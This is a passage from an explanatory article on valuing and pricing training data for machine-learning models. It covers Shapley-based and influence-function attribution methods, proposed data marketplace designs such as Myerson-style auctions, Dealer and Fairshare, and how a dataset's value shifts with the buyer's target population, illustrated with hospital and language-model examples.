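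learning rate × (gradient of the record · gradient of the validation case)

where the learning rate sets the size of the step and the dot multiplies the two gradients number by number and adds the results. Adding up these credits over the whole run gives the record's value.

This first-order version treats the records in a batch as independent, so A and B would each get full credit for the same lesson if they appeared together. A second-order version subtracts credit when other records in the batch push the model in the same direction. The first-order version takes barely longer than ordinary training because the program reuses numbers it computes anyway, while the second-order version takes about twice as long.

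Wang and colleagues report errors below 10% for the first-order approximation and below 4% for the second-order one. These errors are for the change in loss from a single step, with the 20% most extreme cases left out. They do not measure how well the final values match the effect of leaving out the data and retraining. The method is designed to divide up the improvement in one particular run, and does not account for how the run would have differed without a seller's data.

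The credit therefore depends on when the model trains on a record. For a mathematical text, the value of general web pages was positive in the first few steps, then negative, and finally near zero. The average credit per record shrank as training went on. Shuffling evens this out for a large dataset, but a seller whose material the developer saves for the final stage could earn quite a different amount from one whose material is used first. The developer also needs the validation cases before training starts, or must at least save copies of the model during training.

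Indirect evidence supports these values. About 16% of the records in a sample of the Pile, a collection of training text, had negative second-order values, and among them were blocks of empty space and meaningless symbols. A new model trained without the negative records reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. In another test, the researchers had GPT-4 write texts on topics similar to those of three training passages. Among some 320,000 passages, the original ranked on average about 146th by In-Run value and about 20,900th by overlap in wording. The values evidently reflect more than shared wording, although the correct rank is unknown.

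The formulas assume the simplest training rule, stochastic gradient descent, but Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW, the usual choice today, which rescales the step for every parameter. This mismatch is a source of error. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on a related method, SGD-influence, which also traces how a record's effect carries through later steps. They left one record out of one step, reran the rest of the training and compared the actual change with the estimate. On GPT-2, the rank correlation between the two was 0.37–0.48, and it rose to 0.73–0.84 when they rewrote the formula for AdamW. On Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67.

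Like the old method, the rewritten one needs computation proportional to the number of training steps. Its errors grow with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps, so its estimates are least reliable for records used early in a long run. Deng and colleagues did not test In-Run Data Shapley, so its error rates could differ, but it makes the same assumption about the training rule.

### Influence functions

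Influence functions start from the finished model and estimate a leave-one-out effect: how a prediction would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. The formula is

influence = g(test) · H⁻¹ g(train)

where the two g's are gradients and H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients themselves change as the parameters move. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it would have 10¹⁸ entries. All practical versions compress it, and most compress the gradients too.

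In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared several versions on GPT-2 small with 233,000 training examples. Their main measure was the linear datamodeling score, which tests whether the values predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026). The prediction for each subset is the sum of its members' values, and the score is the rank correlation between predictions and actual outputs.

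| Method | Score | Storage | Time for 487 test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 3.5 minutes |
| LoRIF, least compressed | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 4.8 minutes |
| LoRIF, most compressed | 0.14 | 4.1 GiB | 3 seconds |

EK-FAC is slow because it recomputes the training gradients for each batch of questions, while the other methods store them. Li and colleagues also checked estimates against real leave-one-out effects on a small task with 1,024 examples. They removed 50 examples one at a time and trained with 50 pairs of random seeds to average out noise. The rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA.

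A rank correlation of 0.4 is better than chance but a weak basis for setting prices. If both sets of values follow bell curves, it means about 64% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

LoRIF can run on large models. For Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, its best setting needed 1.3 TiB of storage and took 14 minutes to process 1,000 texts, after an initial pass through all the training data to compute the gradients. Retraining a model of that size is infeasible, so Li and colleagues used a weaker test. They trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much more probable the text in question became. The increase was 0.39% with LoRIF and 0.18% with LoGRA. This confirms that the top examples are relevant, but it doesn't test the values of the rest of the 3.8 million examples, whose owners would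 also expect to be paid.

*Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation on language models, found that influence functions give their highest scores to examples that are relevant on average but do not always have the property in question. An example can score high because of some other feature that happens to occur alongside that property.

### Valuing whole datasets

Buyers in a data market choose among whole datasets, and adding up the values of individual records is an unreliable way to value a dataset. In *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training*, Zeng, Jung and colleagues (2026) instead value each dataset as a unit for post-training, the stage at which a developer adapts a general language model to particular tasks. Their method computes an average gradient for each dataset, using a small preview, and another for the buyer's target task. It then looks for the weighted mixture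 of datasets whose combined gradient is closest to the target's. Each dataset's weight is its value, which can be negative if the dataset is harmful.

Zeng and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the three clinics. The target gradient is (1, 1), two identical datasets have the gradient (1, 0.1), and a third has (0, 1). Scoring each dataset separately by its dot product with the target gives 1.1, 1.1 and 1, so a buyer with money for two would buy the identical pair and still lack most of the second component. The joint calculation can give weights of 1, 0 and 0.9, which reproduce the target exactly. In general it minimises

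½ wᵀKw − λ βᵀw

where w is the list of weights, β holds each dataset's similarity to the target, K holds the similarities between datasets, and λ sets how much the match with the target counts. A limit on the total size of the weights stands in for the buyer's budget. The first term penalises buying the same thing twice. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false optimum for a computer to get stuck in.

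In the example, weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 would match the target equally well and have the same total size, so the calculation doesn't determine whether the first two sellers share the credit or one gets all of it. This needn't matter to a buyer choosing what to purchase, but a platform that used the weights to divide money would need an additional rule, such as Shapley's symmetry axiom.

With tens or hundreds of datasets, solving for the weights adds almost no computation beyond that needed for the gradients. The whole procedure ran more than 100 times faster than methods that retrain on many selections, with similar results. To check its accuracy, Zeng and colleagues took eight languages that might help a model with Danish, trained on each of the 56 possible groups of three, and compared the predicted improvement on Danish text with the actual improvement. The best version replaces the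 single gradient with the total change in the parameters after brief training on each dataset. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the actual improvements, and four of its top ten groups were among the true top ten. The correlation was 0.18 without the penalty for overlap. The version with ordinary gradients had a correlation of −0.13, which was not significantly different from zero.

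The differences in the Danish experiments were also small. The method's best selection of languages scored 46.24 on a test of general knowledge, compared with 46.15 for the best random selection. On Thai mathematics problems the gap was wider, 41.6 against 38.4. Zeng and colleagues treat their values as a ranking for one task and one training procedure, and do not assume that absolute prices apply to other tasks or procedures.

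### Small models as stand-ins

Computing the values on a small model and using them for a large one would further reduce the computation needed. Zeng and colleagues used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to score seven datasets for their effect on instruction following, then used the scores to choose training data for models with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. The largest model scored 71.2 when the selection accounted for overlap and 70.1 when it did not. Across the three models, the improvement ranged from 0.4 to 2 points.

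Both selections used scores from the small model, so the experiment shows that correcting for overlap still helps after the transfer. It does not compare the small model's ranking with one computed on the 70-billion-parameter model itself. In a separate test on Malayalam, the researchers made that comparison for a 4-billion-parameter model, and its own scores led to better selections than scores borrowed from other models. The ranking of the UK Biobank centres also changed when Ghorbani and Zou switched between much simpler models. If a seller's pay depended on a stand-in model's ranking, the choice of stand-in would be worth disputing.

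## How would a measured contribution become a price?

A contribution measured in accuracy points does not determine how much the buyer pays in total or how much of that each seller gets. Each of the three clinics has a Shapley value of 4.67 points, so each is entitled to a third of the payment, whether the hospital pays $50,000 or $400,000.

Agarwal and colleagues designed a marketplace that sets the price buyers pay and divides the revenue among sellers. Other proposals offer buyers a menu of models, let sellers name their own prices, or add a quality premium to a price per token.

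### Bidding for accuracy

A sale in the marketplace of Agarwal and colleagues has seven steps:

1. The platform sets a price p per point of accuracy before the buyer arrives.
2. The buyer brings a prediction task, with labelled cases for training and testing, and bids b for each point of improvement.
3. If the bid is at least p, the platform uses all the data at full quality. If the bid is lower, the platform degrades the data by adding random noise or blanking out entries. For a bid of half the price, it might blank out half the entries.
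4. The platform trains a model and measures the gain on the test cases.
5. It charges the buyer according to the bid and the gain.
6. It divides the payment among the sellers by their Shapley values, with a deduction for near-copies.
7. It adjusts p for the next buyer.

The buyer gets the model's predictions and never sees the data, so sellers don't have to worry that the buyer will pass on copies. Degrading the data for low bids gives buyers a reason to bid higher, even though there could be a copy for everyone.

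The charge in step 5 follows a rule that the economist Roger Myerson published in 1981. If G(z) is the gain the buyer would get by bidding z, then

payment = b × G(b) − ∫₀ᵇ G(z) dz

If a bid of zero brings no gain, the buyer pays for each increment of accuracy at the lowest bid that would have obtained it.

Suppose p is $40,000 and a point is worth $30,000 to the hospital, as before. The three clinics' images add 14 points at full quality. For simplicity, suppose also that the gain is proportional to the share of the images the platform uses.

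| Bid per point | Share of images | Gain | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 50% | 7 points | $70,000 | $140,000 |
| $30,000 | 75% | 10.5 points | $157,500 | $157,500 |
| $40,000 | 100% | 14 points | $280,000 | $140,000 |

The hospital does best by bidding what a point is worth to it. Raising the bid to $40,000 would bring another 3.5 points for $122,500, or $35,000 each, which is more than they are worth to the hospital. Lowering it to $20,000 would save $87,500 but lose points worth $105,000. If it bids honestly, the hospital pays an average of $15,000 a point, well below p, because p is only the bid needed to get full quality. If the missing images reduce every combination's gain by the same proportion, each clinic gets a third of the payment, or $52,500.

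Agarwal and colleagues prove that honest bidding is always best under this rule, as long as a higher bid never leads to a less accurate model. They call this assumption mild and say essentially all machine-learning methods satisfy it. But extra data can make a model worse, as Compton and colleagues found with X-rays from a second hospital. If a buyer adds purchased images to its own, a higher bid could leave it with a worse model, and the proof would not apply.

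The shape of the gain curve also affects how much the sellers earn. The first images usually help more than later ones. If the gain grew with the square root of the share of images supplied, a 75% share would raise the hospital's accuracy by 12.1 points instead of 10.5, but the hospital would pay only about $121,000. Most of that gain would be available at low bids, so its price under the rule would be low.

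### Learning what to charge

The platform starts with a list of possible prices, each equally likely to be chosen. After each sale, it calculates what it would have earned from that buyer at each price, then raises the chance of choosing the prices that would have earned more next time. With the hospital's bid of $30,000, the platform would have earned $140,000 at a price of $20,000, $210,000 at $30,000 and $157,500 at $40,000, so the chance of choosing $30,000 rises the most.

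Agarwal and colleagues prove that as the number of buyers grows, average revenue approaches what the best single price would have earned. The shortfall is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of buyers, so halving it takes about four times as many. This pricing method might work for thousands of small firms buying forecasts, but large data deals are too rare for it.

The best single price may also be a poor one. In one of their examples, one type of buyer needs only the first dataset and another type needs only the second. The platform would earn the most by charging each type the value it places on the dataset it needs, which requires two prices. Their marketplace keeps one price for everything because calculating separate prices for many datasets would take far too long.

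Dividing the revenue is slow too. The paper gives a formula for how many random orderings of the sellers the platform must sample to estimate the Shapley values to a chosen precision. The platform would need about 74,000 orderings for 100 sellers to keep the error to at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. It can at least do this after the buyer has left.

The model leaves out some of what makes data hard to sell. It assumes that sellers already have their data, can't improve it and have no privacy concerns. It also assumes that each buyer comes to the market only once and doesn't care who else gets the same data.

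### Versions of a model

A platform can avoid bidding by offering a few models of different quality at fixed prices. *Dealer* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a marketplace in which a broker trains several versions of a model and adds a different amount of random noise to each. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that the model would come out nearly the same with or without any one record. A number called ε limits how much a record can affect the result. A low ε means more noise, which improves privacy but usually makes the model less accurate.

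The data owners tell the broker how much they want to be paid, based on their Shapley values and how much they mind losing privacy. The broker then surveys potential buyers about which version they want and what they would pay, and chooses the prices that bring in the most revenue.

These prices have to follow two rules. A better version can't cost less than a worse one, and a version can't cost more than a set of cheaper versions that can be combined to match it. Suppose the versions with ε of 1, 2 and 3 cost $10,000, $18,000 and $35,000. Privacy losses add up, so someone who buys the first two versions has two models with a combined ε of 3. If they can combine these into one as good as the third, they save $7,000. The broker therefore can't charge more than $28,000 for the third version.

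Each version also has a "Shapley coverage", the share of the total Shapley value that belongs to the datasets used to build it. The broker tries to get as much coverage as its budget for paying data owners allows. But coverage can be a misleading guide to quality when datasets overlap. Clinics A and B together have two-thirds of the total Shapley value, and so do A and C. A buyer who paid for coverage would therefore pay the same for either pair, even though A and B raise accuracy by 10 points and A and C raise it by 14.

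### A menu with a stopping time

Han, Galhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Pricing for Data-Augmented AutoML Marketplaces*, instead list measured quality on the menu offered to buyers. They start from AutoML, a cloud service that searches for a good model for the customer's data and charges for computing time. Their platform also searches a pool of outside datasets for columns that could improve the customer's data, and charges mainly for the quality of the result.

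The platform publishes a price for every level of quality before the search begins, and every customer sees the same prices. During the search, it shows the latest model's score at regular intervals, such as every five minutes. The customer can continue the search, buy a model or leave. For example, the hospital might see a model with 88% accuracy at 40 cents a prediction, and an hour later one with 91% at $1. The hospital also pays a small fee for computing time, even if it buys nothing.

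The customer has to decide when further searching is no longer worth the fee. Han and colleagues show how to calculate the best stopping point if the customer knows how likely each change in score is from one interval to the next. The platform would publish these probabilities as guidance.

To set the menu, the platform needs records of earlier searches and an estimate of how much different kinds of customers value each level of quality. Han and colleagues prove that a limited number of searches is enough to get close to the best possible revenue if the search fee is negligible. By their formula, if no customer values a prediction at more than $1, about 740 searches are enough for a 95% chance of coming within five cents of the best average revenue.

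Customers don't submit bids, so they can't bid less than the model is worth to them, and they know the model's score before they pay. The amount each customer values the model at can vary in any way with its score, which matters for a hospital that can use only a very accurate model.

These designs largely calculate the price of the model separately from the payments to data owners. *TripleWin* (2025) sets both at once. Each model producer pays a dataset's owner a fee whenever it trains on that dataset. Higher fees raise the producer's costs and the price of the model, while higher bids for the model raise the fees for the datasets that contribute most.

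### Fairshare: letting sellers set the price

Much training data for language models comes from human annotators, who may stop working if the pay is too low. *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, models a market in which this can happen.

The buyers in Fairshare are companies that build language models. Each has a budget and an estimate of how much money each dataset's improvement to its model would be worth. Within its budget, it buys the collection of datasets whose estimated value exceeds the price by the most. Sellers arrive one at a time and choose the price that will earn them the most. Everyone can see the estimates, so a seller can work out who will buy at any price. In reality, sellers may know things that buyers don't, such as their own costs. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data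 Prices?* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) examines markets in which sellers could misreport those costs.

A buyer will pay at most the value a new dataset adds or the money left in the budget, whichever is less. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues prove that the seller's best price always equals one buyer's maximum. Suppose one hospital would pay up to $90,000 and another up to $50,000. At $50,000 both hospitals buy and the seller earns $100,000, while at $90,000 only the first buys and the seller earns $90,000. Any price in between also loses the second hospital but earns less than $90,000 from the first. The seller therefore charges $50,000, which Zhang, Jiao and colleagues call the fair price. The cost of producing the data affects only whether selling is worthwhile.

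#### Why a buyer might agree to pay more

A buyer with bargaining power could push the price below this level. Fairshare assumes that an underpaid seller is less likely to return in each later period. In the simulations, the chance of staying is the price paid divided by the fair price, so a seller who gets 90% of the fair price has a 90% chance of staying each time. After ten such payments, the seller has a 35% chance of remaining.

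In their illustration, a dataset is worth 2 to the buyer in every period, the budget is 1, and the fair price is therefore 1. The buyer counts each period's gains at 95% of the previous period's. If it pays a constant price p and the chance of staying is p, its total gain is

(2 − p) / (1 − 0.95p)

A buyer who pays nothing gains 2, and then the seller leaves. Paying 0.9, a 10% discount, gives the buyer a gain of about 7.6, and paying the fair price gives 20. A buyer who expects to need new data for a long time therefore does better by paying the fair price.

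This result depends on Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' assumption that the budget is smaller than the value of the data. If the budget were 2, equal to the data's value, the fair price would also be 2 and the buyer would gain nothing in any period. The buyer would do better to take the data once for free and lose the seller. The proof therefore doesn't show that buyers who can afford the full value of the data benefit from paying it.

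In the model, sellers with the best data might also leave first. If every seller gets $10, one whose fair price is $20 has a 50% chance of staying, and one whose fair price is $100 has a 10% chance. This resembles the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", where buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling. In Fairshare, though, buyers can see which data is better and still choose to pay everyone the same.

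#### The simulations

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues first tested whether data valuation helps buyers choose what to buy. They set up separate markets for training questions from public datasets, with about 37,000 questions in mathematics, 10,000 in medical diagnosis and 16,000 in physical reasoning. Each seller owned one question. The buyers were three small language models, two with about a billion parameters and one with 410 million.

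The buyers valued each question in one of four ways: the same value for every question, a random value, its overlap in wording with 200 sample questions, or how well its gradient matched the gradients of those samples. The researchers then trained each model on up to 4,000 of the questions bought for it and tested it on new questions.

Overall, the models did better when buyers valued questions by their wording or gradients than when they valued them randomly or equally. Purchases were cheapest with equal values, followed by gradients. These results support using data valuation to choose data, but the prices in the experiment were numbers between 0 and 1, and no annotator received them.

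A second set of simulations compared pricing methods over 100 periods, with ten sellers and two buyers. One buyer's budget was between 95% and 100% of the value of all the data on offer, and the other's was between 90% and 95%. Depending on the method, sellers received the fair price, a fixed fraction of it, a random amount below it, or a flat payment of 10% of the average dataset's value, which represented current practice on annotation platforms.

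Sellers earned the most with fair prices throughout. In the medical market, the richer buyer did better with low prices at first, but fair prices gave it the highest total gain after 32 periods. This took longer when the buyer cared less about the future, with 38 periods needed if it valued each period at 99% of the one before and 44 if it valued each at 98%. The poorer buyer also gave up early gains for later ones. The results for mathematics and physical reasoning were similar.

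With every other pricing method, trade soon collapsed because the sellers had left, but this result depends largely on the assumed chance of staying. A seller whose fair price equals the average value has a 10% chance of staying after each flat payment. Out of ten such sellers, one would remain on average after the first period, and probably none after the second. The simulations show what would happen if annotators behaved this way, but don't test whether they do. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues cite studies from as early as 2009 of low pay on annotation platforms, and those platforms have not run out of workers. New workers can replace those who leave, which the model doesn't allow.

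They also describe a royalty version, in which the buyer pays a share of what the finished model later earns. If the X-rays turned out to be worth $90,000 and the share was 40%, the seller would get $36,000. This suits a buyer who has little cash or doubts that the data will help, but the seller shares the risk.

### Tokens with a quality premium

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, propose a simpler rule for text, which needs no bids or negotiations:

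price = base price × number of tokens × (1 + β × score)

The quality score runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how much it affects the price. At a base price of $5 per million tokens and a β of 2, a 10-million-token source would earn $50 with a score of 0 and $150 with a score of 1.

A quarter of the score comes from a training-free check of how unpredictable the text is, whether it is well formed, and how varied its sentences are. The source's leave-one-out value makes up 35%, and influence functions and Shapley values make up 20% each. Xu and colleagues compute these values on a very simple text classifier instead of a language model. Although the method is called "token-level", it scores documents and sources, not individual tokens.

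Each part of the score compares the sources on offer with one another, so the best gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however small the difference. A seller's price can therefore change when another seller joins the market. Even a source that makes the model worse earns the base price, and a longer one earns more. The formula adjusts a price by volume and doesn't calculate what the improvement is worth to the buyer.

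Xu and colleagues tested the method only on a very small scale. The leave-one-out values ranked sources in much the same order as the measure of "realized utility", but both came from the same classifier. They acknowledge that this agreement shows the method is consistent with itself but doesn't show that it predicts what would help a language model. Influence scores often ranked the sources in roughly the opposite order to realized utility, yet by default they make up a fifth of the total.

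### Theorems, simulations and trades

None of these results comes from real trades.

| Design | What its authors proved | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Honest bids are best; revenue approaches that of the best single price | Nothing; the results are theorems |
| Dealer | How close some of the broker's algorithms come to the best choice | The algorithms, on chess data and artificial data |
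| AutoML menu | A limited number of searches gives a nearly optimal menu | A working search system and simulated sales |
| Fairshare | The seller's best price; when the buyer should accept it | Simulated markets with real questions and small models |
| Token pricing | Nothing about prices | A very small study and an artificial test with duplicated text |

The theorems hold for any market that meets their assumptions, but the assumptions about people are the hardest to check. Nobody knows how quickly annotators leave when they are underpaid, or whether a hospital can say what a point of accuracy is worth. Simulations usually assume answers to these questions. Zeng and colleagues describe a benchmark for choosing training data, which also uses simulated marketplaces with fixed budgets and several pricing schemes.

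### When only a good enough model will do

A price per point assumes that every point is worth the same. Suppose instead that the hospital's doctors will not use the software until it is 12 points more accurate than it is now. The software is then worth nothing below that accuracy and $420,000 at or above it.

If the hospital spread this value over the 14 points on offer, it would bid $30,000 a point. At a price of $40,000, it would get 10.5 points and owe $157,500, as in the table above, but it couldn't use the software.

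Agarwal and colleagues would build the minimum into the measure of gain, so that the gain counts as 0 below 12 points and 1 at 12 points or more. The hospital would then bid $420,000 for the whole improvement. If the price for full quality was $560,000, it would again get 75% of the images and 10.5 points, but it would pay nothing. If the price was $420,000, it would get all the images and pay $360,000, the lowest bid that would have reached 12 points. The hospital would still do best by bidding honestly.

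This change weakens the revenue guarantee, because the proof assumes that a small change in price has only a small effect on the buyer's payment. The hospital's payment rises to $420,000 as the platform raises its price to $490,000, but at any higher price the hospital falls short of 12 points and pays nothing.

The sellers' shares change too. C can reach 12 points with either A or B, but not alone, and A and B can't reach it together. If the clinics are added one at a time, C's images bring the model to 12 points in four of the six possible orders, and A's and B's in one each. From a payment of $360,000, C would therefore get $240,000 and the others $60,000 each, whereas equal shares would give each clinic $120,000. The platform has to convert accuracy into money before it computes the Shapley values. If it divided the points first and converted them afterwards, it would underpay C, whose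 images the hospital needs to reach 12 points.

Fairshare can include a minimum by making the buyer's value jump at certain scores. But its sellers arrive one at a time, so the price each can charge depends on the order. If A arrives first, its 10 points are worth nothing alone, so it can't sell at any price above zero. If A then offers its images for next to nothing, C can charge almost the full $420,000. If C arrives first, the positions are reversed.

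Zhang, Jiao and colleagues also consider a buyer who fears rare disasters. Suppose a medical model earns $100 when its training data is sound and loses $10,000 when it isn't. The buyer loses $102 on average if the chance of sound data is 98%, and gains $49.50 if it is 99.5%. The data is worth buying only when that chance is above about 99%. A buyer can therefore require a minimum probability of sound data even when the average return rises steadily with that probability, without a sudden jump.

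The AutoML menu best suits the hospital that needs a minimum score. The hospital can wait until the search reaches that score, then compare the price with $420,000 and buy or leave. If the search never reaches it, the hospital pays only the search fee.

All of these solutions need an accurate score, because a small error matters much more near a minimum. With 400 test cases, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time has a standard error of about 1.1 points. An error of that size changes the value by about $33,000 for a buyer who values each point at $30,000, but it costs $420,000 for a hospital whose model is just above the minimum on the test cases and just below it in use.

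## Why is the same dataset worth more to one buyer than to another?

How much a dataset improves a model depends on the mix of cases the buyer will use the model on, which researchers call the target distribution. A children's hospital and a clinic for the elderly could train the same program on the same X-rays and see quite different improvements, because their patients differ. The dataset therefore has no definite contribution until someone chooses a target distribution. A platform measures accuracy on a set of test cases, which may not match the buyer's. *Eigen-Value* (2025), which proposes a valuation method for changing conditions, notes that most methods measure contributions on cases like the training data.

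### Two sellers and two groups of patients

Suppose a model estimates average resting heart rate separately for children and for adults. Within each group, heart rates have a variance of 1, in suitable units. An average over n patients from a group then has an expected squared error of 1/n. This is the model's excess error for that group, the part that more data can remove.

Seller A has records of 90 children and 10 adults, and seller B has records of 10 children and 90 adults. If a fraction q of the buyer's cases are children, the excess error is

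with A's data: q/90 + (1 − q)/10

with B's data: q/10 + (1 − q)/90

| Children among the buyer's cases | Error with A's data | Error with B's data |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| 50% | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 5% | 0.096 | 0.016 |

A children's hospital would have six times as much error with B's data as with A's, and the reverse would be true for a clinic that sees mostly adults. If a platform tested both datasets on an even mix of patients, it would price them equally, which wouldn't reflect what they are worth to either buyer.

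In this example, records of adults can't make the estimate for children worse. But most real models use the same parameters for everyone, so data that helps one group can harm another, as Compton and colleagues found with X-rays from two hospitals. The same dataset can therefore have positive value for one buyer and negative value for another.

### Adding up the value for each case

The general rule follows from linearity, one of the Shapley axioms. Let u(x, S) be the score on case x of a model trained on the collection S, and let p(x) be the share of such cases in the target distribution. If performance is an average over cases, then

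U(S) = Σ p(x) × u(x, S)

By linearity, the Shapley value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the Shapley values. If v(i, x) is the value of dataset i when case x is the only test case, then

Shapley(i) = Σ p(x) × v(i, x)

For a buyer whose cases have the shares q(x) instead of p(x), the dataset's value changes by

Σ [q(x) − p(x)] × v(i, x)

A dataset gains value when the cases it helps with become more common. If it helps equally with every case, its value stays the same however common each case is.

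If the excess error with no data is 1 in both groups, seller A's Shapley value is 0.539 for children and 0.451 for adults, and seller B's values are the reverse. For a buyer whose population is 95% children, A's value is 0.535 and B's is 0.455. If the share of children falls to 5%, A's value drops by 0.9 × (0.539 − 0.451), or about 0.08, to 0.455, and B's rises to 0.535.

A's share of the payment falls only from 54% to 46%, much less than you might expect from the errors in the table. Both sellers get most of their credit for replacing a blind guess with a rough estimate, which either dataset can do. Leave-one-out values are also linear, but they would give A 94% in the first case and 6% in the second. The choice of formula affects how much a seller's income depends on who is buying.

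The rule doesn't hold for scores that aren't averages, such as worst-group accuracy or a payment that depends on reaching 12 points. It also assumes that the platform tests the same models on both mixes. If a developer uses the validation set to choose the model's settings, a new mix can lead to a different model, which changes the values for single cases too.

### When reweighting can correct a price

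A platform that has stored a dataset's value for each validation case can reprice the dataset for a new buyer without training another model. It weights each case by its frequency among the buyer's cases divided by its frequency in the validation set, then averages the weighted values. This gives the right value under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, as long as the validation set contains every kind of case the buyer will meet.

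The corrected value may be imprecise. Suppose the validation set has 950 children and 50 adults, but 95% of the buyer's patients are adults. Each adult then gets a weight of 19 and each child a weight of about 0.05, so the 50 adults determine almost the whole result. These 1,000 cases are about as informative as 55 cases drawn from the buyer's own patients, according to the usual formula for weighted samples.

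The platform also has to know how often each kind of case occurs. It can count children and adults, but not every combination of fields in a medical record. A common solution is to train a classifier to tell the buyer's cases from the validation cases, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a case a probability s of being the buyer's, the ratio of its frequency among the buyer's cases to its frequency among the validation cases is s/(1 − s). Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, used such ratios to compare the patients of different hospitals. They limited s to between 0.01 and 0.99 to keep the results stable, so no case could count more than 99 times.

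Reweighting can't help with cases that are missing from the validation set. If it has no adults, there are no values for adults to reweight, and A's and B's data look the same to the platform whatever they would do for adults. It is possible to limit the error on unseen cases by assuming that answers change gradually. Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Learning Where to Learn*, prove that

error on the new mix ≤ error on the old mix + (L₁ + L₂) × W

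Here L₁ and L₂ are the fastest rates at which the correct answer and the model's prediction change with the input. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the old cases would have to move to become the new ones. If both rates are 1 and the distance is 0.1, the error could rise by up to 0.2.

This limit is loose for setting prices because a dataset's contribution is the difference between two models' errors, and those errors could change by different amounts. The assumption also suits physical measurements better than diagnoses, since two nearly identical X-rays can have different diagnoses.

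Reweighting doesn't correct for concept shift either, because the inputs are as common as before and every weight is 1. If the correct answer to a yes-or-no diagnosis flips, right and wrong predictions swap, so each dataset's value for that case, measured by accuracy, changes sign. Data that helped the model apply the old definition of pneumonia now lowers accuracy on that case by as much as it used to raise it. The platform can relabel the validation cases and score the saved models again, but the relabeling requires a doctor who applies the new definition.

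### Revaluing data for a new target

Nottingham's data had negative value for predicting colon cancer, which may be an early example of a source that did not suit its target. Ghorbani and Zou suggested that Nottingham's patients differed from the general population, citing the lack of a statistically significant age difference between ill and healthy patients there (p = 0.14).

This explanation is only a hypothesis. The 22 UK Biobank centres supplied an average of about 145 records each, so a test on one centre could easily miss a real difference in age. A more direct check would be to value the Nottingham records on Nottingham patients, for whom they might well be useful.

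In other experiments, Ghorbani and Zou valued training data by how much it improved a model's performance on cases from a different source. They removed the records with negative values, weighted the rest in proportion to their values, retrained the model and tested it on further cases from that source.

| Training data | Target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search images of seven skin conditions | Specialists' images | 29.6% | 37.8% |
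| Face photographs, 21% of women | Faces balanced by sex and skin colour | 84.1% | 91.5% |
| Notes from a university veterinary hospital | Notes from a private veterinary practice | 87.5% | 90.1% |

In the experiment on identifying a person's sex from a photograph of their face, every photograph with a negative value showed a man, and the most valuable fifth showed women. The training set already had plenty of men, so more of them did little for a balanced target. These experiments show that values computed for the right target can improve a model, but they don't separate the effect of removing records from that of reweighting the rest. The valuation also needed labelled target cases, which a buyer could also have used for training.

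### Reversals in hospitals and in text

Shen, Raji and Chen tested how the same data affects different buyers, using intensive care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained more than 28,000 models to predict which patients would die, with 1,500 training patients per hospital. Adding data from hospital 443 to a hospital's own data raised the AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 and lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. The test sets had 400 patients and most hospitals had death rates of 5–10%, so each result depends on about 20 to 40 deaths. The 0.01 drop could be noise, but hospital 243 clearly has more reason to pay for the data than hospital 420.

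Data from similar patients was more useful. At hospital 199, adding data from the three hospitals with the most similar records raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Shen, Raji and Chen measured similarity with a classifier like the one described above. The classifier's scores are a rough guide, since across all pairs of hospitals they correlated at only −0.30 with the change in performance when a model trained at one hospital was used at another. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race were not significantly related to that change.

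For text data, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a reversal much like the example of A and B. The researchers filtered one large collection of web pages in several ways, each time keeping the pages most similar to examples from a particular test, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a description.

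| Data selected for | Score on TriviaQA | Score on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| HellaSwag | 15.6 | 61.5 |

Testing on a wider range of tasks does not remove the problem. When the researchers selected pages for ten standard tests together and trained for longer, the model scored 66.5 on those tests and 44.2 on a separate set of 39. A model trained on pages chosen by a general-purpose quality filter scored 64.8 and 46.3. A buyer comparing the two selections on the ten standard tests would choose the first, even if its own tasks were more like the other 39.

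Values can also be fairly stable. *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value* (Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2021) valued 2,000 chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia. The values were highly correlated across different learning methods, ways of extracting image features, and validation cases. However, the training images and main validation cases came from a single NIH collection, so this stability may not extend to a buyer with different patients.

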